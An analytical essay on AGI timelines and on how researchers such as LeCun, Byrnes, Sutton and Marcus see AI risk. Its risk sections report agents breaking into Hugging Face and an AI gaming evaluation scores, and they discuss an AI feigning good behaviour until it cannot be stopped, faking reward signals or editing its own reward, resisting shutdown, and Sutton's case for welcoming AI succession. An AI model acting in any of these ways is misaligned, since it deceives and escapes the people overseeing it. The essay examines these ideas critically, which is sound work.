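Nine years have passed since the transformer. The chance that the next comparable advance takes at least nine more years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance that it takes at least three more is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance as large as deep learning is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five.

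The rule gives these chances that the next comparable advance will have arrived:

| Last comparable advance | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 25 | Within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 36% | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 24% | 38% | 61% | 76% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 8% | 14% | 30% | 46% |

Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as the people betting on language models expect to wait, so needing a new paradigm is a poor reason to expect AGI only in the indefinite future. He is right about that, but the same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to the transformer, and more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. Its tail is so long that the average wait is infinite. The rule is an equally good argument against being sure that AGI is far off and against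 being sure that a replacement is near.

### Which advance to count from

The result depends mostly on the starting event. Alexander thinks that AGI will probably use deep learning, and 2017 is a reasonable starting point for LeCun, who wants to keep deep networks and change what they predict. That date suits Sutton less well. The Decoder reported that he thinks current deep learning methods need "a thorough reworking", so he may be waiting for an advance at least as large as the one in 2010. Byrnes expects an algorithm that isn't a deep network at all, so the last row of the table, with a median of 59 years, may be the right one for him. However, it seems odd to assume that 59 years of work on neural networks have taught researchers nothing about where to look next.

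Alexander also picked his landmarks with hindsight. Hardly anyone in 2017 knew that the transformer would become one. One commenter on his post had dropped out of an AI doctorate in 2016, believing that deep learning was a fad. The next landmark could already be in print, perhaps in LeCun's 2022 paper or in an obscure one. If so, researchers only need time to make the idea work.

### Whether one advance is enough

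Hassabis suspects that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. If the search for each follows the odds for a nine-year wait, a single breakthrough has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and the median wait is 9 years. If AGI needs two, and researchers can't start looking for the second until they have the first, the chance of having both within three years falls to about 4% and the median rises to 28 years. If they can look for both at once, the figures are 6% and 22 years.

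Nobody knows how many breakthroughs another route would need. LeCun has compared the work to crossing mountains when you can see the first one but not whether there are fifty more behind it.

The Alberta Plan, which Sutton drew up in 2022 with colleagues at the University of Alberta, has 12 steps. He told Sequoia Capital that the second, getting deep networks to learn continually, is almost the most important, and he hopes for a much better version of it within a couple of years. The second half of the plan deals with how an agent forms abstractions, and Sutton calls the whole plan "within reach".

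In the same conversation, his co-founder Javed gave five to ten years as the time until hardware could run their planned agent on 20 watts. If computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will grow about tenfold in five years and 100-fold in ten, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. Javed said this would be possible "with the right algorithms", but nobody can predict from the hardware trend when those will arrive.

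### Whether discoveries get harder

Researchers usually find the easy ideas first, so the next advance might take longer than the last. Alexander replies that growing fields add researchers, which roughly cancels this effect. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace still held for most of that time. AI has gained researchers unusually quickly, and AI systems now help with the work, so Alexander regards his waiting times as upper bounds.

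Another part of his argument weakens this. He says that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume. But if the companies don't look for a replacement until then, most of those extra researchers aren't helping to find one sooner. Oak Lab plans to grow slowly to perhaps ten or fifteen people.

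A few months also looks optimistic. Javed thinks a new kind of learning algorithm will almost certainly not match existing systems at first, and says that a large laboratory with a product to sell can't accept results that get worse before they get better. A company whose models had stopped improving would have more reason to try, but it would still have to choose among several proposals that all looked worse than its current models.

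Alexander has a better argument about what happens after the discovery. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company could give a new method enormous computing power almost immediately. This should hold for a method like LeCun's, which runs on the same chips and learns from stored video, but less so for an agent that has to spend months gathering experience. Javed also doubts that anyone could add Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing model, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they learn everything else, and so have to start from scratch.

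### If language models are the only reason for short forecasts

One of Byrnes's readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. This reader argued that people expect AGI soon because language models have done so well. If the models turn out to be a dead end, nobody has a compelling reason to expect something much better in the next five or ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, if it has one. And if language models stopped improving after showing some intelligence, that wouldn't mean researchers were one insight away from the rest.

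Alexander's own rule gives some support to the point about neuroscience. Mountcastle published his idea of a common circuit throughout the cortex in 1978. If we count the 48 years since then as time spent waiting for somebody to work out what the circuit computes, the rule gives a median wait of another 48 years and a 25% chance that somebody will do it within 16.

The claim about forecasts is only partly right, because Sutton and Legg gave their dates before the transformer existed. Giving up on language models should still lengthen the expected wait. Suppose you gave language models a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2035 and gave everything else, independently, a 20% chance. The combined chance would be 52% (1 − 0.6 × 0.8). If you then decided that language models were hopeless, it would fall to 20%, which is much lower but still too high to ignore.

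### A lifetime of computing for $200,000

Another reader answered that cheap computing is a reason to expect progress whatever happens to language models. In 2025 a training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly the number a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. The reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

The number of operations is plausible. Thirty years is almost a billion seconds, and a brain doing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a rate between Moravec's estimate and Carlsmith's, would perform about 3 × 10²³ in that time. The price is a little low but of the right order of magnitude. A B200 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 95,000 hours, so $200,000 would cover the rental only at just over $2 an hour.

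How soon another route could succeed depends on how many experiments researchers can afford. LeCun's and Silver's companies each raised a little over $1 billion in their first rounds, enough for about 5,000 runs of this size at the 2025 price if they spent it on nothing else. A university group with $1 million could afford five, and by 2030 it could afford more than thirty. Many more researchers will soon be able to test ideas at the scale of a human brain, which could speed up progress if a lack of such tests has been holding it back.

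But a lifetime's computation is not enough by itself. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 fell far short of an adult human's abilities. The comparison also leaves out evolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used a human lifetime as one of several benchmarks for how much computation training AGI might take. Another was all the computation nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations, more than 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. A good algorithm would avoid most of that, but the argument from cheap computing assumes that people can find one in a few thousand tries.

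The reader who made the argument thought that, without language models, it shouldn't raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above roughly 25%. Alexander's rule gives 38% or 53% over the same period, depending on the starting event.

### Would somebody have found it already?

Nobody has found a method much better than language models, even though one would be worth a fortune, which might suggest that none exists. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook something so profitable for years, but he has found a few cases, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands than usual.

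These comparisons are weak because nobody was spending billions of dollars trying to improve suitcases. Neural networks are a stronger comparison. By 1986 researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers, but most of the field showed little interest until about 2012, when large datasets and fast graphics chips produced results that were hard to ignore. A good method can evidently be neglected for 25 years after publication because nobody has the computing power to show how good it is.

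A remaining objection is that a great method should first appear in weaker versions. V-JEPA 2 and Monty might be such versions, but so might a dozen other systems, and nobody can yet tell which of them will fail.

### Which route arrives first

If language models do reach AGI, another route matters only if it gets there sooner. Alexander's rule gives rough odds. If language models would take four years, the chance that another advance as important as the transformer arrives first is 4/13, or 31%, and somebody would still have to develop it. If they would take fifteen years, the chance is 15/24, or 63%. People who expect language models to succeed soon can therefore reasonably pay little attention to the alternatives, even if they think one of them is better.

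The timeline also depends on the definition of AGI, since a language model might do most office work years before any machine can learn as efficiently as a person.

### Language models as inventors

Language models could help researchers develop the technology that replaces them, even if they never become AGI themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models suggest changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best ones go into the next round. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, cutting the training time by 1%.

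A search that keeps only the highest-scoring attempts works when a computer can score each one quickly and the score is a good guide to what people want. There may be no such score for a new way of learning. If Javed is right that a new method will do worse than existing systems at first, the search will discard it in the first round.

The reader who saw no replacement coming soon also thought that language models would have to surpass human researchers before they could invent one. That seems too strong, because a model can speed up the search without having the ideas. Suppose four-fifths of the work on a new method is programming and running experiments, and one-fifth is deciding what to try. If agents do the programming and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28% as long (0.2 + 0.8/10), so nine years become about two and a half. The shares are made up, and agents can't do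 much to shorten experiments that occupy a data centre for weeks, but even models that never have an original idea could bring the date forward a good deal.

This fits what agents could do in the summer of 2026, when they handled all the engineering for two research papers but the original authors rejected the results. It also means that language models could hasten brain-like AGI even if Byrnes is right that they can't invent important new concepts.

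### The expert surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines". Its demanding definition of AGI required a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

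Reports of such surveys often omit the condition that it happens this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, then the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner, but they are using easier definitions. In July 2026 their median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. That question requires one system to pass a typed conversation test, a test of common-sense reasoning and a school mathematics exam, and to play an old video game. Their median date for the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car, was October 2032. A language model with a good robot could meet those conditions without satisfying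 LeCun or Chollet.

Wording can matter even more than the choice of tasks. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts were a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks.

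Several of the people who want to move beyond language models are more optimistic than the institute's panel. Sutton puts even odds at 2040, Sutskever gives a range of 2030 to 2045, and Chollet's five-year estimate ends in 2030. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the panel's test requires expert performance in every desk job. Part of it probably arises because people who start a company to build human-level AI tend to think it can be done within their careers. Chollet, LeCun, Hawkins and Sutton are each confident enough to spend years on a different plan, but at least three of them are wrong unless more than one plan works or the answer combines their ideas.

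## What the view implies about risk

If any of these plans works, someone will have a machine that can think at least as well as people do. A researcher who doubts language models will expect a different kind of machine, and perhaps a different arrival date, but can't tell from those doubts alone whether it will be safe. Conclusions about the danger also depend on other assumptions, which differ widely among these researchers.

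| Researcher | Extra premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Engineers will choose the machine's objectives and build in guardrails | Extinction isn't worth worrying about |
| Byrnes | The machine will get its aims from rewards, and nobody knows how to write a reward that makes it care about people | AGI could kill everyone, perhaps with little warning |
| Sutton | The most intelligent beings gain power in the end, and people can think of them as their offspring | AI will succeed humanity, and people need not regret it |
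| Marcus | Unreliable systems do harm long before they are generally intelligent | Governments should regulate AI now |

### LeCun's guardrails

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in her headline, though, referred more narrowly to that year's incidents with rogue agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

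LeCun expects his own design to be safer than a well-contained language model. Developers make a language model behave mainly by fine-tuning it on good and bad answers, which may not prepare it for an unusual request. In slides for a talk at Harvard, he called for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design (LeCun, 2024). His planner looks for the actions with the lowest predicted penalty, so engineers could add a penalty for harming people, and the planner would apply it to every plan.

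Suppose a robot has to carry hot soup across a kitchen where a child is sitting on the floor. Each second adds 1 penalty point. If the robot predicts that its person detector will register someone within half a metre of the pan, it adds 100 penalty points.

| Plan | Seconds | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the pan over the child | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Walk round the child | 18 | 0 | 18 |
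| Throw a blanket over the child, then carry the pan over | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The penalty rules out the first plan, and users can't remove it with clever wording, which is a real advantage over fine-tuning. But the robot chooses the third plan because the engineers wanted it to protect people, while the rule they wrote was about a detector. They could add a rule about blankets, but a better planner would consider more plans and probably find another gap in the rules.

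*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun's 2022 paper doesn't specify the guardrails or how the system would learn to adjust them. But it also says that because the world model only makes predictions, people might be able to read what the machine expects to happen and reject a plan before it acts. A guardrail that refers to the child and not the detector would still require engineers to find the machine's own concept of a person among numbers that it learned for itself and may keep changing.

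LeCun's remark about the Hugging Face attack also fits this objection. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. An objective-driven machine would pursue its objective just as faithfully, so a bad objective would be as dangerous as an insecure sandbox.

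According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the risk to that of flying and expects careful engineering and regulation to deal with it. Engineers made airliners safe partly by investigating crashes and fixing the causes. This approach works if people survive the early failures and the machine doesn't resist being fixed.

LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals their drive to survive and compete, and that machines won't have it unless someone builds it in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has answered that a machine with an ordinary goal, such as fetching coffee, may resist being switched off even without an instinct for survival, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off.

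### Why Byrnes finds no comfort in a dead end

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models won't be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, but he answers "No no no, a million times no" to the question of whether this makes fears of extinction foolish. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says he would be slightly less worried if he thought language models were enough.

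Byrnes argues that large language models learn mostly by imitation. When people are kind, it usually isn't part of a plan to betray someone later, so a model that copies human behaviour mostly copies sincere kindness. He expects their successor to learn its behaviour from rewards instead. In his example, people who see a man queue for ice cream learn how to get it, and most also feel some pull to behave as others do. A machine without human social drives would learn how to get ice cream but feel no such pull. It could understand exactly what people want and still treat them as obstacles or tools.

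In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes uses three pie charts to illustrate how training changes a language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after pretraining 60% of its behaviour is sincerely nice, 5% is nice only until a chance for betrayal comes along, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes the last group, but raters can't tell the first two apart, so those become about 92% and 8%. RL with verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, including cheating, so the 8% grows. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would never have had the sincerely nice 60%. He expects that if language models did reach superintelligence, it would take so much RL that they would lose most of this advantage.

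Byrnes also doubts that people would notice the danger in time. Today, if a trained agent does something its developers don't want, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. A very good planner would anticipate this and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Earlier agents might try to deceive people and fail, but Byrnes expects developers to train away the visible failures and think they had solved the problem. The research could therefore produce impressive and profitable systems for years before it became dangerous "rather sharply".

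One reader asked whether unfamiliar algorithms might be easier to control. Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with AI that relies much more on RL, not with a complete unknown. So his extra pessimism depends on his forecast of what will replace language models, and it would be weaker for, say, one of Chollet's short programs if people could read it. He says that without new techniques you could be "all but certain" that a kind-seeming AGI was pretending. I think that's too confident, since nobody has built such a system and his main evidence comes from people and much simpler agents.

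Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn that AI could kill everyone. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind. Yudkowsky's warnings date from the early 2000s, long before the transformer, and Byrnes believes Yudkowsky puts only medium odds on the fatal AI being a language model. Even Sarah Constantin, who says she isn't an "AI doomer", accepts that AGI would by default kill everyone. Showing that language models are a dead end would do little to rebut any of these views.

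### The reward in the "era of experience"

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) applied this argument to Silver and Sutton's plan to have a neural network set and adjust each user's reward. Byrnes agreed with them that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but did not agree that this plan would make it do what people want.

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the agent's daily reward is

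steps / 1,000 + satisfaction out of 10.

If the agent coaches the user well, the tracker counts 8,000 steps, satisfaction is 8 and the reward is 16. If it straps the tracker to a paint shaker, the tracker counts 100,000 steps, satisfaction is 0 and the reward is 100. The user complains, so the network divides the steps by 100,000 instead of 1,000. Coaching now earns more than the shaker, 8.08 compared with 1, but an agent that uses the shaker and also forces or fakes a satisfaction score of 10 earns 11.

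Silver had discussed a similar problem on DeepMind's podcast, using the story of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He suggested that if the reward accounted for human distress, the system would change its behavior as soon as the paperclips upset people. Byrnes answered that the system could also reduce signs of distress by drugging or threatening people. He wrote that letting the network combine 100 measurements would create "a 100-dimensional snake pit" if every combination rewarded something dangerous.

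Even a reward that perfectly captured what the programmers wanted might not make the agent safe. The agent judges a new plan by its own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong in situations the agent has never been in. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they don't want to become an addict. The drug would bring a large reward, but the person has learned to judge it as bad, and some people even take medicine that blocks the pleasure. This is admirable in a person, but the equivalent in an AI would be editing the reward its programmers had given it.

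Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would remove much of its incentive to seize control, but also most of its ability to make long-term plans. Byrnes reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI probably needs long-term goals.

Silver and Sutton offered their plan as a sketch, and Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes admits he may have misread a vague description. But his examples still show that measuring consequences and asking users whether they are happy doesn't make a system safe. A commenter suggested developers may have to solve this problem anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon. The Hugging Face attack, more than a year later, suggests companies still had trouble keeping agents within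 their instructions.

### Sutton's case for succession

In his interview with Patel, Sutton argued that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now:

1. No government or organisation runs the world on humanity's behalf, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
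4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton called all four steps "sure to happen", but about ten years earlier he had given the second a 10% chance of never happening. If each step were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all four would be 66%. LeCun rejects the fourth step, and the cleverest people often don't have the most power. Sutton can reply that differences in intelligence between species matter more than differences among people, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees.

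Succession could be inevitable and still be terrible, so he gives separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and AI would mean they had succeeded. He also sees succession as a great transition in the history of the universe, from life that copies itself without understanding how it works to beings that can design their successors. He says people can choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring or as strangers.

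Patel accepted the four steps but didn't find them reassuring. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would give them power because they are related to us. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. He also said that change should be voluntary. That doesn't fit easily with an inevitable succession, because people can't refuse something that will happen anyway.

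Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever with a global dictatorship. To Byrnes, the obvious third option is to build it so that it cares about people. Working adults, for example, could get rid of their pets and retired parents and take their belongings, but they don't want to. Native Americans often helped and allied with European settlers, but this didn't stop the settlers from later breaking their treaties. Byrnes accepts Sutton's statement that he isn't arguing for human extinction.

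Sutton does see a related danger for AIs. An AI that absorbed what one of its copies had learned might also take in "hidden goals" and lose its mind, so it would have to be careful. People have at least as much reason to check an AI's goals before giving it power.

### Marcus on harm without AGI

In his 2023 essay "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", Marcus said his immediate concern was "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but in use everywhere. A system that invents facts can give dangerous medical advice, and one that writes fluently can help people spread propaganda or commit fraud. This argument doesn't require any forecast of AGI. When Marcus testified to the US Senate that May, he called for safety reviews like those for medicines before AI systems go into wide use, and for an agency to monitor the systems afterwards.

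Marcus sees the models' weaknesses as a reason to regulate them. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun fears extinction less than regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Both could be right, because a safety review might prevent harm and also cost more than a small company could afford. Agents that can carry out real break-ins strengthen Marcus's case for acting before AGI, though they are dangerous as much because of their skill as because of their unreliability.

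### Could a pause on large training runs backfire?

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus signed it. Byrnes also wants AGI to come later, but the following month he wrote that such a pause would probably be counterproductive if AGI needs something very different from a language model.

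He thinks a better algorithm could reach AGI with no more computing power than GPT-4 used, and perhaps far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, the rough figure for a human lifetime, would be about 70 times smaller, so the letter would have allowed it. A pause could bring the algorithm sooner, because companies that couldn't build larger models would compete to find better methods, and smaller groups could catch up with them.

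One reader replied that better language models help people write code and do research, so stopping their growth would also slow the search for a new algorithm. Byrnes agreed this was a consideration, but expected the models to help about as much as other software tools. Suppose a pause moved enough people into research on new algorithms to make it 20% faster. If the better models prevented by the pause would have made that research 10% faster, a year's pause would bring the dangerous algorithm about a month closer. If they would have made it 40% faster, the pause would delay the algorithm by more than two months.

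Nobody has measured either effect, and Byrnes said he wasn't very confident in his answer. The reader's point looks stronger than it did in 2023, because agents can now do all the engineering for a research paper. In June 2026 Byrnes still compared the role of language models in inventing a new kind of AI to that of tools like GitHub.

They also disagreed about how a pause would affect later ones. It could give governments practice, or it could look like an overreaction and make the next pause harder. The reader thought the second risk was manageable if the organisers said in advance what they wanted to achieve, such as a certain amount of safety research. One reason Byrnes listed for a pause was that he might be wrong about language models. Someone who gives them even a 30% chance of reaching AGI has to weigh the time a pause might gain if they do against the time it might lose if they don't.

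Instead of a pause, Byrnes proposes the secrecy he already asks of researchers. To encourage it, he wants managers to stop basing pay and promotion on publications, and he points out that SpaceX publishes much less than AI companies do. He doesn't expect this to gain much time, but says he has no better idea. LeCun wants AI development to be open, and papers such as *LeWorldModel* publish the details of his method. If LeCun is right that world models lead to human-level AI, Byrnes would want researchers to keep such papers to themselves.
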